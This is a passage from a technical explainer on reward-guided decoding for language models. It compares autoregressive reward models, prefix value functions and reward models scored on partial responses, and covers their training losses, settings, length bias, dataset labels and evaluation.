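$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

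Training a prefix value function requires a trajectory-level reward model and responses sampled from the base model. In CD-FUDGE, the simpler of two variants, developers score each complete response and train a network to predict that score from every prefix. A single score is a noisy target because the same prefix could have ended in many other ways. But the squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average score across those possible endings, which is the prefix's value.

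The other variant, CD-Q, uses the final reward as a target only for the complete response. For every other prefix, the target is the network's own prediction one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities. CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model did not generate, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training.

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses the same steering rule. Its network returns one number per text, so the method runs it only on the k tokens the base model ranks highest and gives every other token their average value. In a summarization test with k = 20, GPT-4 chose the method's summaries over the best of 128 base-model samples 49% of the time, and the method used at most a sixth of the compute. The method needs the base model's output probabilities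 but not its weights, so Han and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3.5 through an API.

Mudgal and colleagues found that token-by-token steering barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness, likely in part because the value functions were inaccurate. Even on complete responses, they scored the preferred one higher in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores. Blockwise steering worked much better. In this version, the base model generates several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest value.

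### Why the expected reward is not quite the right quantity

Han and colleagues' rule does not in general solve the KL-regularized problem, although they present it as the solution. The value function describes what happens if the base model finishes the response without help, but in practice the program keeps steering it. The value function therefore undervalues a token that can lead to a rare but excellent ending, because the program can steer towards that ending later.

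Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, replace the average reward with the soft value, which a known result shows to be the exact answer:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

This works because multiplying the base model's probability of a prefix by exp(V_soft/β) gives the sum of base probability times exp(reward/β) over all responses that begin with that prefix, which is the share of the whole-response target that the prefix should receive. The soft value is also the maximum, over all ways of continuing from the prefix, of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model.

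Zhou and colleagues constructed an example in which the expected-reward and soft-value rules disagree badly. Going left at the first step always gives a reward of 0.1. Going right gives the base model a reward of 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.05, so the expected-reward rule favors left. If the base model goes each way half the time, a program using this rule at β = 0.1 goes left 62% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.44. At β = 0.01, where steering should be stronger, it goes left 99% of the time and averages only 0.11. With the soft value, the program almost always goes right at either setting and then steers to the reward of 1.

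Zhou and colleagues also compared the two on math problems, using a 1-billion-parameter value model to steer 8-billion-parameter base models. Across two base models and two test sets, the soft value was 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than Controlled Decoding, with a KL divergence from the base model two to three times lower. Their method also uses a different loss and a second round of data collection. Each added about one or two points in their tests, so the accuracy gain may have little to do with the formula.

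For rewards of 0 or 1, such as the correctness of an answer, a developer can switch between the expected-reward and soft-value formulas without further training, because the average reward is the probability p of success and the soft value is β log(1 − p + p e^{1/β}). However, the soft value is very sensitive to small probabilities. At β = 0.1, raising p from 0.1% to 1% multiplies a token's weight by almost ten under the soft value, but by only 1.09 under the expected-reward rule. Slight errors in a network's estimates for unpromising prefixes can therefore steer generation badly.

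Steering also produces text that the base model would rarely write, and a value function trained only on base-model samples may be inaccurate on such text. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the steered model begin a response and the base model finish it, then train the value function on the result.

### What an ideal ARM computes instead

The ARM described by the expressiveness theorem has a prefix score that looks much like the soft value. With S(x, y_{≤t}) again the sum of exp(reward) over all complete responses that begin with y_{≤t}, and S(x) the sum over all responses to the prompt, its token rewards add up to

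$$\sum_{s \le t} \log \pi_r(y_s \mid x, y_{<s}) = \log S(x, y_{\le t}) - \log S(x)$$

The last term is the same for every prefix of a response to the same prompt, so only log S(x, y_{≤t}) matters for steering.

Like the ARM's score, the soft value at β = 1 is the logarithm of a sum of exp(reward) over continuations, but it multiplies each term by the base model's probability of writing that continuation. The ARM's score omits this probability, so it overrates endings that the base model seldom writes and favors long responses.

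The logarithm of S is the highest sum of average reward and entropy that any model can achieve when generating the continuation, where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible continuations. The ARM itself achieves this maximum. An ideal ARM therefore scores a prefix as if the ARM were going to generate the rest, although the steered base model will actually generate it.

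In the four-response example, the three methods compare as follows at β = 1, with the ARM's constant left out.

| Score | Who writes the rest | Value after A | Value after B | Probability of writing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Base model, unsteered | 0.22 | 1.61 | 20% |
| Soft value | Base model, optimally steered | 0.59 | 1.61 | 26.5% |
| Ideal ARM | The ARM | 2.30 | 2.30 | 50% |

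After A, the unsteered base model writes the valuable 1 only 10% of the time, the optimally steered model writes it 50% of the time, and the ARM would write it 90% of the time. The ARM therefore rates A far too highly for this base model, while the expected-reward rule rates it slightly too low. The expected-reward rule achieves 96% of the possible improvement over the base model in reward minus KL divergence, and the ARM achieves about 60%.

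In Zhou and colleagues' example, the ARM does better. If each outcome is a single response, an ideal ARM would steer right almost every time at β = 0.1, because it gives the rare reward of 1 full weight. The expected reward undervalues good endings that the base model seldom writes, while the ARM overvalues them. Which error is worse depends on how easily steering can produce such endings.

### Token rewards as advantages

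In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the situation before the choice. Xu and colleagues suggest reading the ARM's token rewards as advantages, which would mean that they reflect how a token affects the rest of the response. They rely on the regret preference model of Knox and colleagues, in which people judge behavior by how far each choice falls short of the best available one, instead of by the total reward. They also rely on the contrastive preference learning work of Hejna and colleagues, which showed that if people choose this way, a model that minimizes the ARM's loss recovers the optimal advantages for a problem that rewards both high return and high entropy.

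The sums S lead to the same interpretation without the regret model. If log S is the value of a prefix, a token reward is the change in value from adding that token. The reward is never positive because the value of a prefix already includes every possible continuation.

For ordinary preference pairs, the regret model predicts the same choices as the Bradley-Terry model if early and late tokens count equally. Over a complete response, the advantages add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, and that value cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The two models could disagree if labelers compared unfinished responses, since these can differ in the final reward they are expected to reach.

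A developer should still be careful about treating a trained ARM's token rewards as explanations. The advantages are those of an ideal ARM that writes the rest of the response itself. A trained ARM also starts as a language model, so a low token reward may only mean that a word is unusual in that position. A developer can distinguish unusual words from dispreferred ones by comparing the token's log-probability before and after preference training.

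### An ARM ranks tokens but does not grade drafts

An ARM's next-token probabilities add up to one at every step, no matter what the response already contains. If a draft includes an insult that lowers the reward of every possible ending by 5 points, the sum S for each possible next token shrinks by the same factor, about 148, so the ratios between the sums don't change. The ARM's next-token rewards are therefore the same as if the insult had not lowered the reward.

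The penalty does appear in the insult's token rewards, and therefore in the running total. But that total also falls with almost every harmless token, and its zero point depends on S(x), which nobody can compute. Even an ideal ARM's total can mislead, as in the four-response example, where it is −0.69 after either letter although A is a much worse start for that base model.

A penalty shared by all the next tokens cancels out of token rewards. This doesn't harm token-by-token steering, because the expected-reward and soft-value rules also normalize at each step and cancel the same penalty. The missing penalty matters when a system has to compare different drafts, stop one early or go back and rewrite part of it. A prefix value function predicts a reward on a fixed scale, so a developer can set a threshold below which the program abandons the draft.

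Blockwise selection uses the same ability and can save a lot of compute. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded longer responses, choosing among 6 continuations per block with CD-Q gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete responses.

### Scoring fragments with an ordinary reward model

A third option is to give unfinished text to a trajectory-level reward model, as ARGS does. This needs no new training, and many such models are freely available. However, *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give unfinished text any score.

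When the reward of a response is written as a sum of token rewards, training determines only the total, and infinitely many sequences of token rewards have the same total. For example, a model could give zero to every token except the last, which receives the correct reward for the whole response. This model would fit the preference data perfectly, but steering with it would leave the base model unchanged until the last token.

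An ARM also learns only from complete responses, but its token rewards must be logarithms of probabilities that add up to one. With this constraint, the rewards of all complete responses determine the score of every fragment. An ideal ARM therefore avoids the problem, but a trained one avoids it only partly.

Rashid and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They took 40 pairs of summaries, cut most of them short and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. A reward model trained on complete text agreed with the human choices 80% of the time on complete summaries, 50% when they were cut to three quarters of their length, 43% at half and 50% at a quarter. Agreement on the shortened summaries was no better than chance, but with only about ten pairs at each length, the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to judge them.

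Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging pattern in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. They used a small reward model to score responses to 50 prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset after each block of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens. The correlation between scores for the partial responses and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, the partial scores therefore ranked 71% of response pairs in the same order as the final scores after one block and 92% after three.

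These results are compatible with the theorem, which proves only that fragment scores can be arbitrary. They are also less useful for steering than they look. By the third block, the model has processed up to three quarters of the response, so a high correlation is unsurprising. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between prompts, which do not help in choosing between continuations of the same prompt.

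Fragment scores are least reliable early in a response, where the choice seems to matter most. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance of scores among sampled continuations fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and that using more of a fixed search budget on early blocks generally gave better responses. For choosing individual tokens at the start of a response, where the fragment may be only a few words long, even 0.51 is probably too optimistic.

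As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on partial responses. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and assume that the better response also has the better beginning. With enough data, the model should learn how likely a response with one beginning is to beat a response with another. This makes it a kind of prefix value function for responses completed by the people or models that wrote the dataset. The match can only be approximate, because averaging Bradley-Terry preferences over different endings does not generally give preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

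The remedy helped on summaries of Reddit posts, where its average reward was 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for Controlled Decoding. On dialogue the three scored −0.88, −0.97 and −1.08, and the differences were not statistically significant. ARGS scored higher than Controlled Decoding's trained value function on both tasks, even though its fragment scores are arbitrary in theory. The theorem is a good reason to test a reward model on fragments before using it, but it does not show that the model will fail.

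### Data, cost and reuse

The table compares the practical requirements of the three options for one attribute.

| | ARM | Prefix value function | Ordinary reward model on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Preference pairs | Base-model responses with reward scores | Preference pairs |
| Base model needed for training | No | Yes | No |
| Forward passes per generated token, besides the base model's | One | One, or one per candidate token | One per candidate token |
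| Must share the base model's tokenizer | Yes | Only if it scores all tokens in one pass | No |
| Use with a new base model | No retraining | Retraining in theory | No retraining |
| Can grade an unfinished draft | No | Yes | Unreliably, especially early on |

If the reward comes from human preferences, a value function requires training a trajectory-level reward model first and then the value function itself. Reward models for several attributes can score the same base-model responses, which reduces the sampling needed per attribute. Value functions are more attractive when a program can compute the reward, as with response length or the correctness of a math answer, because then no one has to collect preferences.

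An ARM's single forward pass gives it only a limited advantage, because a value function can also have one output for every token in the vocabulary. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two value function designs, this version was about one percentage point less accurate on math problems than a network that scored candidates one at a time. Scoring candidates separately is practical if the network is small. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per token with a model about one twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter base model adds 47% to the compute. Like an ARM, a small value function can also steer a much larger model. Zhou and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter value model raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition math from 60.6% to 63.1%.

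ARMs should have the clearest advantage over value functions when they are reused with a new base model. Rashid and colleagues argue that a value function must be retrained for every new base model because its definition includes that model's continuations. But Mudgal and colleagues moved their value functions to other models in the PaLM 2 family without retraining, and the results were on par with choosing the best of several complete responses. Related models probably continue a text in similar ways, so the old predictions remain roughly right. The argument for retraining is stronger when the new model behaves very differently, for example when it refuses requests that the old one answered.

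Reusing an ARM requires no new training, but the size of its steering error can change with the base model.

Expected-reward value functions trained separately for each attribute can be combined in a weighted sum. Because the average of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their averages, the result is the value function a developer would get by training on the weighted reward, apart from estimation errors. Soft values and ARM scores do not add up this way, because each is the logarithm of a sum or average over continuations. Mudgal and colleagues used the additivity of expected-reward value functions to add a length penalty to a helpfulness and harmlessness score during generation, which kept responses from growing longer but lowered the win rate.

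Experiments have not yet settled which approach steers better. Xu and colleagues compared their ARMs with ARGS, Transfer Q and several other methods, but not with Controlled Decoding or Value Augmented Sampling. A developer could compare the two approaches by training one ARM and one value function for the same attribute, starting from the same small model, and measuring the rewards they achieve at equal KL divergence from the base model.

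## Training one model for each attribute

Training an ARM takes about as much work as training an ordinary reward model on the same preference pairs, and that work is repeated for each attribute. The hardest choices are the labels and β_r, the scale factor in the loss. Unlike DPO's loss, the ARM loss contains no reference model, which makes training sensitive to response length.

### Separate labels for the same responses

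Labeling one set of response pairs once for each attribute is cleaner than training each ARM on an unrelated dataset, because unrelated datasets would also differ in topic and writing style.

To build the dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had small Llama-based chat models answer prompts, most of which asked for something harmful. With AI assistance, 28 annotators then marked which response in each pair was more helpful and which was more harmless. Most experiments with several ARMs use PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, which contains 10,000 pairs from the same project.

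Labelers answer separate questions about each attribute more consistently than one question about overall preference. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that labelers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% on overall preference. If every labeler matches the majority view equally often, these rates imply that about 81%, 79% and 74% of individual labels match it, respectively, so even the separate labels are quite noisy.

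Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned three models with each kind of label. With separate labels, the tuned models beat the originals on helpfulness in 87–88% of comparisons, against 81–84% with overall labels. Harmlessness improved too, though the difference was negligible for one of the three models. The training algorithm also differed between the two conditions, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

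The helpfulness and harmlessness labels often favor different responses in a pair. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found such conflicts in 53.83% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a sibling dataset of PKU-SafeRLHF. Two unrelated labels would disagree on 50% of pairs, so this figure suggests that the two attributes were nearly independent in this data, although the paper takes it as a sign of strong conflict.

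Li and colleagues trained a separate DPO model for each attribute on subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, then averaged the models' weights in different proportions. More conflicts made the results worse on both attributes, and at 90% the merged models were hardly better than the model before preference training. But changing the proportions had less effect when there were fewer conflicts, so discarding conflicting pairs may reduce control over the balance between attributes.

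Both results have a simple explanation. Without conflicts, the two models get identical training data, so they learn the same thing and their weights don't matter. If the labels conflicted on every pair, one model would learn the reverse of the other, and equal weights would roughly cancel them out. The same reasoning applies to ARMs, so developers should keep the conflicting pairs, because only those teach the models to differ. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also found that removing conflicts indiscriminately can make a model worse.

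The cost of human labels grows in proportion to the number of attributes. Vu and colleagues reduce this cost by buying each label individually, so a pair might be labeled for harmlessness but not helpfulness. Their method favors labels that are likely to contradict the current model's preference. With 1,800 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the average reward of three models by 0.2 to 1.4 points compared with random selection. On a dataset with five attributes, the gain was at most 0.3 points on averages of nearly 70. They trained a single model for all attributes, so it is unclear how much the method would help with separate ARMs.

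### What the labels mean

A harmlessness label in PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two responses, which may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from the dataset, and the model judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. In one pair, the prompt asks how to hide a license plate to steal gas, and the preferred response helps with the plan while the rejected one does not.

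An ARM trained on pairs in which both answers are bad mostly learns to tell which is worse, and this may not teach it to favor refusals. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Since the ARMs train separately, a developer can keep only those pairs for harmlessness and every pair for helpfulness. The harmlessness dataset is then much smaller, and the two ARMs no longer learn from the same responses.

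The labels also reflect a particular safety policy. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators judged whether a response enabled harm, rather than whether its topic was dangerous. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter policy to the dataset and relabeled some safe responses as unsafe, mainly those that gave neutrally worded facts someone could misuse. A developer with stricter rules would need new labels, because changing the weights cannot add a distinction that the harmlessness ARM never learned.

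HH-RLHF, the other common dataset, has about 160,000 samples in two parts. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports that crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in one part, while in the other they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. Developers should check which response a dataset marks as better, because reversed labels would produce an ARM that rewards harm.

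No response pair in HH-RLHF has human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and none has a label for humor. Lin et al. and Xie et al. therefore scored the responses with three existing reward models, one for each attribute. For each attribute, they treated the higher-scoring response in a pair as the preferred one.

This takes few resources and works for any attribute that already has a reward model, but the ARM also learns the reward model's mistakes. The same three reward models scored the steered responses in these experiments, so a high score shows that the ARM learned to imitate its reward model. People might rate the responses differently.

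Turning scores into labels also discards the size of the difference between them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini judged 93% of the preferred responses and 87% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF to be safe. Both responses in most pairs were therefore judged safe, so a harmlessness label may reflect a trivial difference in score. One remedy would be to drop the pairs with the smallest differences.

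Labels from reward models can also conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that reward models for different attributes systematically disagreed about dialogue responses, while their agreement on summaries was close to chance. Developers should measure the conflict rate on their own training pairs, which only requires counting labels.

### The starting model and the adapter

The starting model should share the base model's tokenizer and already be able to answer prompts. A chat model assigns reasonable probabilities to whole answers and ends them at sensible points, which a model might not learn from a few thousand preference pairs. Xu and colleagues started from 7-billion-parameter chat models. Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.1 billion parameters to steer one with 7 billion.

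Most of these ARMs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the starting model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, is 8 in every LoRA setting these papers report for separate ARMs. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues adapted the query, key and value matrices, which control how the model uses earlier tokens.

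An adapter of this kind has 1.5 million trainable parameters for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 6.3 million for a 7-billion-parameter one, or about 0.1% of each model's parameters. ARMs that share a starting model can share one copy of its weights, which saves memory but not computation.

### The loss

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the ARM loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARM}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)$$

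This is the loss for an ordinary reward model, with β_r log π_r as the reward. The log-probabilities exclude the prompt tokens. The difference m is the margin, and σ(m) is the probability that the ARM assigns to the labeler's choice.

Each update pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, both with a gradient of magnitude β_r(1 − σ(m)). A pair that the ARM already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore has little effect, while a badly misranked pair produces a gradient close to the maximum, β_r.

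Training pushes equally on the reward of every token in a response, including irrelevant ones. If the two responses begin with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly. Over many pairs, the pushes also roughly cancel for words that are equally common in preferred and rejected responses. They add up for a word like "cruel" if it appears mostly in rejected responses, so the model learns rewards for single tokens from labels on whole responses.

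The loss in Lin and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign. The formula uses a label of 1 when the first response is better, but it trains the model to prefer the second. Xie and colleagues print it correctly. Anyone implementing the loss can catch this error by checking that the trained ARM ranks most of its training pairs in the labeled order.

### Choosing beta_r and the other settings

The scale factor β_r determines how far apart the two log-probabilities must be for a given level of confidence. For the ARM to predict a preference with 95% probability, β_r times the log-probability difference must be 2.94. The difference must then be 5.9 if β_r = 0.5, or 294 if β_r = 0.01. A small β_r therefore allows training to change the ARM much more before the loss levels off.

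The table gives the settings for separately trained ARMs.

| Source | Dataset and attribute | Starting model | Trained weights | β_r | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, overall preference | LLaMA-7B-SFT | LoRA | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, overall preference | Tulu2-7B | All | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, helpfulness | Alpaca-7B | LoRA | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
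| Xu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, harmlessness | Alpaca-7B | LoRA | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, both attributes | Alpaca-7B | LoRA | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues | HH-RLHF, three attributes | TinyLLaMA-1.1B-Chat | LoRA | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Xie and colleagues | HH-RLHF, three attributes | Tulu-2-7B | LoRA | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate sets the size of each update. The learning rate for LoRA is a thousand times the rate for training all the weights, so a developer who switches between the two methods has to change it.

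Xu and colleagues do not explain why β_r is 50 times as large for helpfulness as for harmlessness. Lin and colleagues set β_r to 0.01 for both attributes when they retrained these ARMs as a baseline for their own method, so their results for separate ARMs do not come from the original settings.

Training runs can be very short. Lin and colleagues trained on 8,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in batches of 32, which gives 250 updates per epoch. With β_r = 0.001, a margin of 2.94 would require a log-probability difference of 2,944, which an ARM is unlikely to reach in a few hundred updates on typical pairs. The margins then stay close to zero, and every pair keeps about half its maximum weight in the gradient until training stops. In that case, the learning rate and the number of updates determine how large the rewards become, and β_r has little effect.

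The source of the labels also affects the size of the rewards. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so disagreement between labelers limits how large the rewards should get. If a reward model supplies the labels, it picks the same response every time, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Developers who use labels from a reward model should record the margins during training and not assume that two ARMs with the same β_r have rewards of the same size.

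Training a separate model for each attribute takes a modest amount of computing. Xu and colleagues' ARM for HH-RLHF took about 3 hours and 23 minutes to train, 4% longer than their trajectory-level reward model. At that rate, three attributes would take about ten hours, or less if the independent runs were split across several machines. A run on 8,000 pairs should take much less time.

### What DPO subtracts

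DPO trains a language model π_θ with the same kind of loss, but its margin also contains a fixed reference model π_ref:

$$m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta_{\text{DPO}}\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reference is normally a copy of the model from before training. DPO therefore scores a response by how much its probability has risen since then, while the ARM loss uses only its current probability. The two losses would be identical if the reference gave every complete response the same probability, because the reference terms would then cancel. The ideal ARM in the expressiveness theorem likewise counts every possible response equally.

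The reference makes a large difference at the start of training. Suppose the preferred response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80, and the starting model gives the tokens in both an average log-probability of −1.2. The total log-probabilities are then −144 and −96. With β_r = 0.05, the ARM's margin is 0.05 × (−144 + 96) = −2.4, which is negative only because the preferred response is longer, and the loss is 2.49.

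With DPO, each log-probability starts out equal to the reference's, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69, whatever the lengths.

### The pressure on length

In this example, the ARM's force is 92% of the maximum. If the labeler had preferred the 80-token response, the margin would be +2.4 and the force would be 8% of the maximum. A pair therefore initially has 11 times as much influence when the longer response won as when the shorter one did. DPO starts at 50% in both cases.

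This matters even if the labelers have no preference about length. When longer and shorter responses win equally often, their effects on DPO cancel out at the start of training. With the ARM loss, the pairs that favor longer responses dominate until the ARM gives long and short responses similar total probabilities. To reach a margin of zero in the example, the ARM would have to raise the longer response's average log-probability per token from −1.2 to −0.8, lower the shorter one's to −1.8, or do some of both.

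The strength of the effect depends on β_r. The table shows the starting values for the same two responses.

| β_r | Margin if the longer response won | Loss if the longer response won | Force if the longer response won | Force if the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −24 | 24.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | −4.8 | 4.81 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 2.49 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.01 | −0.48 | 0.96 | 62% | 38% |
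| 0.001 | −0.048 | 0.72 | 51% | 49% |

At the β_r that Xu and colleagues chose for helpfulness, pairs in which a much shorter response won have practically no influence at first. A small β_r largely removes this imbalance. This may be one reason low values work well, although none of the three papers gives this explanation.

An ARM can lower its loss partly by making the end token less likely after a short answer. The steered model would then write longer responses, whether or not they are better. This is an inference from the loss, and the published results neither confirm nor rule it out. Xu and colleagues capped responses at 128 tokens in their HH-RLHF test, which would hide much of any increase in length. In that test, GPT-4 preferred the ARM-steered response in 48% of comparisons with a DPO model and the DPO response in 45%.

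Their UltraFeedback experiment is more informative. They compared a 70-billion-parameter model steered by their ARM with a DPO-trained version of the same model. Steering recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO in both raw and length-corrected win rates, so longer answers alone probably do not explain the improvement.

Other losses without a reference model have the same problem. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens and requires the preferred response to score higher by a set amount. In the example, both averages are −1.2, so the two responses start with equal scores.

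That remedy fits ARMs poorly because steering adds up token rewards without dividing by the length, which is unknown until the response ends. An ARM trained on averages might rank responses correctly by average reward but wrongly by total reward. Developers can instead balance the data so that longer and shorter responses win about equally often for each attribute, use a smaller β_r, and compare response lengths before and after steering. Balancing the data removes any link between length and quality in the labels, but not the initial imbalance in the loss.

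### Style comes with the preference

An ARM probably keeps most of its starting model's habits, such as frequent phrases, typical answer lengths and ways of refusing. Steering with the ARM would then pass on these habits along with the preference. This is an inference from how the method works, and none of the three papers tests it directly.

An ARM changes the output even if training has had no effect on it. If the ARM is still identical to the base model and β = 1, the sampler squares every next-token probability and normalizes, so probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The text becomes more predictable, and a judge might prefer it for reasons unrelated to the attribute. In Xu and colleagues' HH-RLHF experiment, the ARM did start as a copy of the base model.

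When the starting model is smaller than the base model, its weaknesses can carry over as well. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their three-attribute experiment, which gives the ARMs a combined exponent of 10, compared with 1 for the base model. At that setting, the 7-billion-parameter ARMs may influence the wording more than the 13-billion-parameter model they were meant to guide.

If all the ARMs come from the same starting model and the weights sum to one, that model's tendencies enter the product with a total exponent of 1/β, so changing the preference vector does not remove them. A developer can measure their effect by using the starting model, before any preference training, to steer the base model at the same β. Any improvement that also appears in this control does not come from the preference labels.

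Dividing out the starting model's probabilities would remove the habits that training left unchanged. Xu and colleagues mention earlier methods that steer a large model with the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model. A developer could train a small model for each attribute with DPO, using the small starting model as the reference, and take the change in each token's log-probability as its reward. This would also remove the length imbalance at the start of training. The rewards could still steer different base models, because the reference is the small model and not the one being steered. Running the starting model would add one forward pass per token, shared across attributes, so a system with two attributes would need four passes per token instead of three.

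## Testing a single model before combining it

When several ARMs steer a model together, a fault in one of them is hard to trace. If the answers are too harmful, the cause might be the harmlessness ARM, its weight, or a helpfulness ARM whose rewards are too large. Developers can avoid this difficulty by testing each ARM alone first.

An ARM has to rank finished responses correctly and also steer generation well, and it can rank well but steer poorly. Published results are mixed. Log-probability rewards often rank reworded text less accurately than trajectory-level reward models do. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, steering with one ARM worked about as well as DPO, but the experiment used models from 2023.

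### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The basic test measures the ARM's accuracy on held-out preference pairs. The ARM ranks a pair correctly if the preferred response has the higher total log-probability, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The score has to be the total rather than the per-token average because steering adds up token rewards.

Because labelers disagree, even an ARM that always matched the majority view would score only about 80% on labels like those in *Safe RLHF*. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) tested DPO-trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on held-out pairs, scoring each response by how much its log-probability rose during training. The models ranked 71–75% of pairs correctly on HH-RLHF and 75–82% on UltraFeedback. An ARM that reaches 70% on HH-RLHF is therefore performing adequately, while one at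 55% has learned very little.

An accuracy of 30% is less worrying than 50%, because it probably means that the labels are reversed or the loss has the wrong sign, and both are easy to fix. Small test sets can give imprecise estimates. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 points either way with 200 pairs and 2 points with 2,000.

The developer should also run the starting model on the same pairs. If it ranks 62% of them correctly before any preference training and the ARM ranks 64% correctly, training on the labels has improved accuracy by only two percentage points.

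Overall accuracy can also hide a length bias. If the longer response is better in 60% of the pairs, a model that always picks the longer response scores 60% regardless of content. Splitting the test set by whether the longer response is better reveals this bias, because the model scores 100% on the pairs where it is better and 0% on the pairs where it is worse.

An ARM can be biased towards either shorter or longer responses. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so an untrained starting model tends to favor the shorter response and scores well on pairs where the longer one is worse. An ARM with 90% accuracy on those pairs and 45% on the rest would score 63% overall, mostly because it still favors shorter responses. The opposite pattern would suggest that the loss has pushed the ARM too far towards long responses. A high score on one group is reassuring only if the score on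 the other is also well above 50%.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but during steering the ARM scores text that the base model is writing. Accuracy on unfamiliar text is therefore a more relevant measure, and log-probability rewards have generally performed poorly on such text.

Lin, Seto and colleagues trained DPO models and trajectory-level reward models on one of three datasets, then tested both on that dataset and five others. The two were about equal on the training dataset, where the trajectory-level model was ahead in 52% of the experiments, but it was ahead in over 90% on the other datasets. The average gap was about 3 percentage points and the largest was 7. DPO's reward also did worse when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the responses, which is roughly how an ARM is used.

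Even a gap of 3 points affected the models trained on these scores. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter DPO model for two more rounds of DPO, using a reward model to label its new responses. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the trajectory-level model, but only to 11.1% with labels from DPO's own reward.

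Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained trajectory-level and log-probability reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, in phrases like "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these phrases perfectly. When tested on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the trajectory-level models still scored 100%, while the log-probability models scored about 2%.

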